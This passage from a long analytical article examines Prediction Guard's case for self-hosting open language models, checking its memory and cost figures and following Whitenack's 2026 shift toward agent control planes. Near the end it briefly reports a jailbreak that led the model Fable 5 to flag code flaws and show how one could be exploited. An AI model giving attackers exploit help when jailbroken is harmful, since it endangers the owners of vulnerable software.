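Prediction Guard could have drawn a better lesson from the case. The Pentagon gave its staff at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and the restrictions also cover contractors' work for the department. A contractor that had built its software around Claude would have faced Whitenack's "model debt" with a deadline. Self-hosting alone wouldn't solve this, since the government could also ban an open-weight model. The warnings in Congress about Chinese models make such a ban plausible.

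### Will it fit in memory?

A company that decides to self-host first has to work out how much hardware to buy, which depends mostly on memory. Prediction Guard's example is a model with 70 billion parameters. At the usual precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so the model needs 140 GB just to load. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 GB, so two of them can hold the model with 20 GB to spare.

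The model also needs memory for the text it is processing. It stores intermediate results for each token, called the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them every time it generates another token. Llama 3.1's 70-billion-parameter version has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes per number, that is about 0.33 MB per token. A context of 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long book, therefore needs about 42 GB, close to the "well over 40 GB" in the diagnostic.

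The total is 182 GB, but two H100s have only 160 GB. The 20 GB left after loading the model would hold at most about 60,000 tokens, shared among everyone using the model at that moment. Prediction Guard bases its cost estimate on two H100s, so the estimate may not apply to a company that wants to give the model whole case files.

It could buy a third chip or compress the model. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of sixteen usually loses some quality, but it cuts the model to around 38 GB and leaves room for two full-length contexts and most of a third. The strongest open models are much larger. The largest version of DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, so even at one byte each it wouldn't fit on eight H100s.

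### When does it pay for itself?

Prediction Guard estimates that running a 70-billion-parameter model on two H100s costs about $75,000 to $139,000 a year. Hardware accounts for $28,000 to $40,000 of this, with the purchase price spread over three years. Electricity and cooling cost $1,500 to $3,000, and staff cost $45,000 to $96,000 for between 0.3 and one full-time engineer. The staff figures are inconsistent, because if 0.3 of an engineer costs $45,000, a full-time engineer costs $150,000, and the upper total should be about $193,000. Prediction Guard acknowledges that the estimate also leaves out backups, hardware support, security assessments and compliance audits.

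It then claims that teams processing 3 to 5 million tokens a day have broken even in roughly 18 to 24 months, which it labels as its own unverified analysis of customers' systems. This claim can be checked against the technical guide, where Prediction Guard puts the API price of leading closed models at "$15 or more" per million tokens. At $15, a company that uses 5 million tokens a day pays about $27,400 a year, little more than a third of the lowest estimate for self-hosting.

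| API price per million tokens | Yearly bill at 5 million tokens a day | Daily tokens needed to reach $75,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| $41 | $75,000 | 5 million |
| $15 | $27,400 | 13.7 million |
| $2 | $3,650 | 103 million |
| $1 | $1,825 | 205 million |

The $2 and $15 rows are based on Prediction Guard's own estimate for May 2026, which is that 60 million tokens a month cost $120 to $900. The $1 row is a round figure for a 70-billion-parameter open model on someone else's servers, and some hosts already charged less in 2025. This row is probably the fairest comparison, because the customer gets the same model either way. To match that price, a company hosting the model itself would have to process about 2,400 tokens per second around the clock.

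Prediction Guard compared its costs with "GPT-4-class" prices at the time of each deployment. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, so an average of $41 was quite possible. The claim also depends on whether engineers' pay counts as an added cost. If the engineers are already on the payroll and the only added costs are $84,000 for hardware, plus electricity, a team using 5 million tokens a day breaks even in 18 months at about $32 per million tokens. A team using 3 million a day breaks even in 24 months at about $40. Both prices fall within GPT-4's launch range, so the claim may well have been true of some early customers.

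It's a bad guide for a company buying now. At $15 per million tokens and 5 million tokens a day, the hardware would take more than three years to pay for itself even if engineers' time were free, and Prediction Guard writes the hardware off after three. With $45,000 of staff time included, the yearly running costs exceed the API bill, so the hardware would never pay for itself.

At Prediction Guard's own prices, a hospital of that size would pay roughly $48,000 to $71,000 a year more to self-host than to use an API. It might still think the extra control is worth the money. Prediction Guard compares the cost with HIPAA penalties, but self-hosting doesn't remove the risk of those penalties. It puts them at up to $2,190,294 per violation, next to an instruction, apparently left in by mistake, to check the figures "before publication".

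## 2026: from the model to the system around it

In the same month that Prediction Guard updated its two guides, Whitenack said on his podcast, Practical AI, that he had mostly stopped thinking about models. In the episode, *The Myth of Model Wars* (7 May 2026), he said that a year earlier he would have been rooting for open models to win. Now he thought the choice of model was "kind of irrelevant", though he immediately added that it was "not totally irrelevant".

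The change in Whitenack's position is smaller than it sounds. In May he gave up the hope that open models would beat closed ones, but he was already selling one API for both in 2023 and warning about "model debt" in 2024. In Practical AI's first episode of 2026, he and Benson described orchestration, the work of coordinating models, tools and data, as the skill that would define AI teams.

### Corn, soy and language models

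Whitenack compared models to farm commodities such as soy and corn. Someone who orders a dish with tofu or corn cares how the kitchen prepared it, not whether the corn was premium or mid-level. He thinks a language model is now a similarly small part of what makes an AI product good.

He knew that open models still scored lower on benchmarks, sets of test questions with known answers. He put the gap at a few percentage points, perhaps a little more, and asked "who cares about benchmarks". This is a problem for his analogy. A miller can buy corn without knowing the farm because inspectors grade it, and benchmarks are the closest thing AI has to those grades. If they have nothing to do with the real world, as he said, a buyer can't easily tell whether two models are interchangeable.

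His exceptions also cover many of the organisations he has always addressed. An air-gapped site has to use an open model because it can't reach anyone else's server. Some industries need one too, as do organisations that must control where their data goes. He would also choose an open model for some tasks that need a very fast response, and for large-scale processing, where he said it was far cheaper. Whitenack granted that closed products are highly reliable and come with service-level agreements, in which the vendor promises a certain standard of service. He thought these products made more sense for customers without special privacy or infrastructure needs.

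So his older case still holds almost entirely for a hospital that wants to keep its records on site. But the exception for large volumes applies only to very busy systems, because of what self-hosting costs.

### From one agent to thousands

If the model doesn't matter much, a company has to put its effort somewhere else, and Whitenack starts with the parts of a single agent. One model writes the text. Another, an embedding model, turns passages into numbers so that software can find similar ones, and a third may sort the results by relevance. The agent also connects to tools and data, often through a standard called MCP, and it has code that sets the order of the work and a screen for the user. Engineers call the software that runs an agent its harness. Replacing the main model changes only one of these parts, so Whitenack compares the model to a software dependency, which developers should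 track for vulnerabilities but can swap for another.

Agents also pass work to each other. In August Whitenack gave the example of a manufacturer that receives a notice from a supplier. One agent reads the notice and recognises a supply problem, a second looks for other vendors, and the result goes into the company's business software as a draft order. This can all happen in the background. If the first agent misreads the notice, the company may have a bad order and no obvious way to find out why.

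Whitenack expects companies to go from their first agent to hundreds and then thousands. He has seen something similar happen with microservices, small programs that each do one job within a larger system. Companies started with four or five and ended up with more than anyone could follow, so they bought monitoring products such as Datadog and Splunk. For the same reason, he thinks they will need to buy software that monitors agents and enforces policy on them.

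He called products like Datadog "very, very sticky", meaning customers find them hard to give up, which is good for the seller. Whitenack was wondering aloud at the time which AI companies would survive, because he had seen model vendors release features that put startups out of business, including some run by his friends. His argument is therefore partly about where a founder can still make money. For the customer, though, a product that is nearly impossible to remove looks a lot like "model debt" owed to a different vendor.

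The argument also doesn't show that good control software will stay scarce. Prediction Guard's *Runtime AI governance platforms for 2026* (2026) compares the company with five competitors, including Noma and Lakera Guard, though it claims that they either send data outside the customer's network or do only part of the job. Anthropic has also published a security framework for agents, which Whitenack and Benson discussed in June, according to Audible's episode list. If many companies sell similar controls, the controls will become a commodity too.

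### A self-hosted product that may contain no model

Prediction Guard's product has changed in the same direction as its founder's argument. An older listing, Intel's *Prediction Guard*, describes a set of privately hosted language models for companies, with built-in filters. The company now sells a control plane, software that sits between a customer's applications and the models they use. According to its Microsoft marketplace listing, the product governs cloud models, self-hosted models and tools together for a fixed price, regardless of the number of users. One Prediction Guard page shows OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2 alongside Alibaba's open Qwen 3.5 as an example of the mix of models the product can control.

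An application that uses the control plane sends its prompt there first. The control plane checks whether that user or agent may use the model, runs the prompt and the answer through guardrails like those Whitenack described in 2024, and keeps a log. It can block a prompt or mask part of it. An administrator can also shut off a particular model, agent or tool connection with what Prediction Guard calls a kill switch.

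"Self-hosted" now describes the control plane, whether or not the customer hosts a model. According to Prediction Guard's *Operational Control of Every Agent Action, Inside Your Boundary*, the product runs on ordinary processors "unless self-hosted models are needed". A hospital could install it in its own server room without hosting a language model there. This is a sensible option for a company with modest use because it avoids the expensive chips. But a buyer who remembers the older pitch might wrongly assume that prompts stay on its own systems.

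Prediction Guard promises to enforce policy "before data leaves your network". The wording is accurate if read closely, because with a closed model the data does leave once the policy has been applied. If a hospital uses Claude through the control plane to summarise a discharge letter, a filter can mask the patient's name, birth date and record number. Anthropic still receives the diagnosis and treatment, because the model needs them to write the summary, and a rare disease in a small town may be enough to identify someone. Anthropic also receives the hospital's instructions to the model and any documents the software added to the prompt. An agent usually reveals more than a single request does, since it keeps sending the model its earlier work and the results from its tools.

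The hospital therefore still needs a business associate agreement, and the vendor's retention rules still apply. Masking protects trade secrets even less, because a filter can remove every name from a chemical company's memo and still leave the recipe in it.

The better use of a control plane is to send sensitive prompts to a self-hosted model and the rest to a closed one. This keeps the main benefit of Whitenack's original advice while limiting the hardware a company has to buy. It also makes the filter critical, because any sensitive prompt it mistakes for harmless goes to the vendor.

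### Benson's doubts about supply

Benson agreed in May that the software around the model mattered most, but he was more worried about where open models would come from. Meta had long been their main Western supporter. He said it had "basically abandoned" Llama, which had fallen behind, and turned to a closed family called Muse Spark. He linked this to the departure of Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who, as Benson understood it, had stayed at Meta on the condition that it published its models. Companies can still use the Llama versions they have, but may not get better ones.

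That leaves Chinese developers in the lead. In August, Whitenack agreed that the Chinese models were "the best". Benson, who works in defence, thought a company was very unlikely to sell the US government a product built on a Chinese open model. So a defence contractor with an air-gapped site, Whitenack's clearest example of a customer who needs an open model, probably can't use the best ones.

For a while in July, other American companies faced the same prospect. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) describes industry leaders' opposition to a possible US ban on Chinese models. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, shared an open letter supporting open weights. Its signers included Microsoft and Meta. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models, since people who run them need chips. Still, the companies would have had less reason to object if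 customers could replace a Chinese model with an American one as easily as they change corn suppliers.

Benson also worried about building a business on a vendor that may become a competitor. Anthropic had released Claude Design about two weeks before the episode, and he thought it had "eaten" startups that offered the same functions through Anthropic's API. A neutral layer lets such a startup switch to another model, but the startup still has to compete with Anthropic.

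### How far apart are the models?

Tunguz, an investor, has charted the best open and closed models using ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes. Closed models were far ahead in 2023. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the two groups stayed close for nearly a year. Closed models then pulled ahead again in 2026 with GPT-5.2 and Claude Fable 5.

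On 16 July the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, thought it showed that open models could "stand toe-to-toe with proprietary frontier ones". Closed developers have since improved their models, and by December the best open models were some months behind the best closed ones.

A lag of some months supports a modest version of Whitenack's claim. A company that wants to sort invoices, which models could do well a year ago, can choose a model on price and privacy. But Kimi K3 is far too big for most companies to host. Even at four bits per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, so a company would need 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips just to load it, whereas Prediction Guard based its cost estimate on two. Most customers who want an open model of that quality will have to send their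 prompts to someone else's servers, as they would with a closed API.

Small gaps in quality also matter more for agents than for chatbots. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 60% of its jobs, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish about 22%. Software that catches and fixes half of the mistakes would make up much of the difference by raising the weaker model to about 47%, but it would also raise the stronger model to about 78%. On these invented numbers, a company would want both the better model and the better software around it.

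Whitenack hasn't offered results showing that the harness matters more than the model. He would need to run several models in one harness and then one model in several harnesses, on real work. The US government's tests give mixed evidence. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores depended partly on the prompt format, but resistance to hijacking depended heavily on the model, so a company that treats models as interchangeable could easily pick a bad one.

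### The Mythos joke

Whitenack thought existing models, used in good agent software, could already transform cybersecurity. He ended the May episode by joking that Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model that had alarmed security experts but wasn't yet on general release, might come out and he and Benson would be back the next week "talking about how models matter so much", though he didn't expect that.

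Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June. Within days a US export-control order forced it offline. *The Weekly Inference*, a column by the law firm Steptoe, calls it the most capable model on the market and reports that it came back worldwide on 1 July, on the condition, which Anthropic agreed to, that the company coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. This counts against Whitenack, because the government evidently thought this particular model mattered a great deal.

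The reason for the order was a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to flag security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. That is close to what Whitenack said existing systems could already do, so the government's alarm doesn't prove that Fable 5 had changed much.

The interruption supports his advice. A company that relied only on Fable 5 lost it for up to three weeks because of a dispute it had no part in, while a company that could switch models could keep working with a weaker one. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, called US AI policy "still a mess", so it could happen again.

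Benson had a smaller problem of the same kind in August. Fable refused to help with one of his side projects, so he switched to other models and kept working, as Whitenack thinks people should. But Benson called the switch "downgrading", which implies that the other models were worse and not interchangeable with Fable. Whitenack's claim that models are a commodity seems right for routine work but wrong for work at the limit of what models can do.

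### McKinsey and the digital workforce

Whitenack made a better argument in the 6 August episode of Practical AI. By then he was less concerned with models than with companies that sell the model, the agent software and the interface as one package. He compared them to consulting firms. Many businesses hire McKinsey for a project and accept its way of doing things, but none would staff the whole company through McKinsey. That would cost too much and leave the business with little of its own. He thinks a company should likewise keep control of its main "digital workforce" of agents and avoid tying it to one vendor, though he added that not everyone could or should do this.

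Unlike the corn analogy, this argument holds even if some models are better than others. Like the warning about "model debt", it also applies to closed models. It does require something to manage the agents, and the same episode advertises Prediction Guard's control plane as a way to "scale your digital workforce".

The cost of running agents may also bring companies back to open models, a point Whitenack mentioned only briefly. He noted that an agent that works for hours or days costs far more to run than a chat. A hundred agents that each use a million tokens a day would use 100 million in total, which is about the volume at which self-hosting becomes cheaper than even an API that charges $2 per million. A company with thousands of such agents would have a strong financial reason to run an open model for routine work, even if it had no secrets to protect.

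The theme continued into the autumn. Practical AI's 3 September episode was called "Less about Models; More about Architecture". The Midwest AI Summit, which Whitenack had promoted on the show all summer, took place in Indianapolis on 15 October. In the podcast's two highlights episodes, Heidi Porter talked about building reliable workflows and Don Barger about deciding what AI should be allowed to do. The published summaries show no further change in Whitenack's own view.
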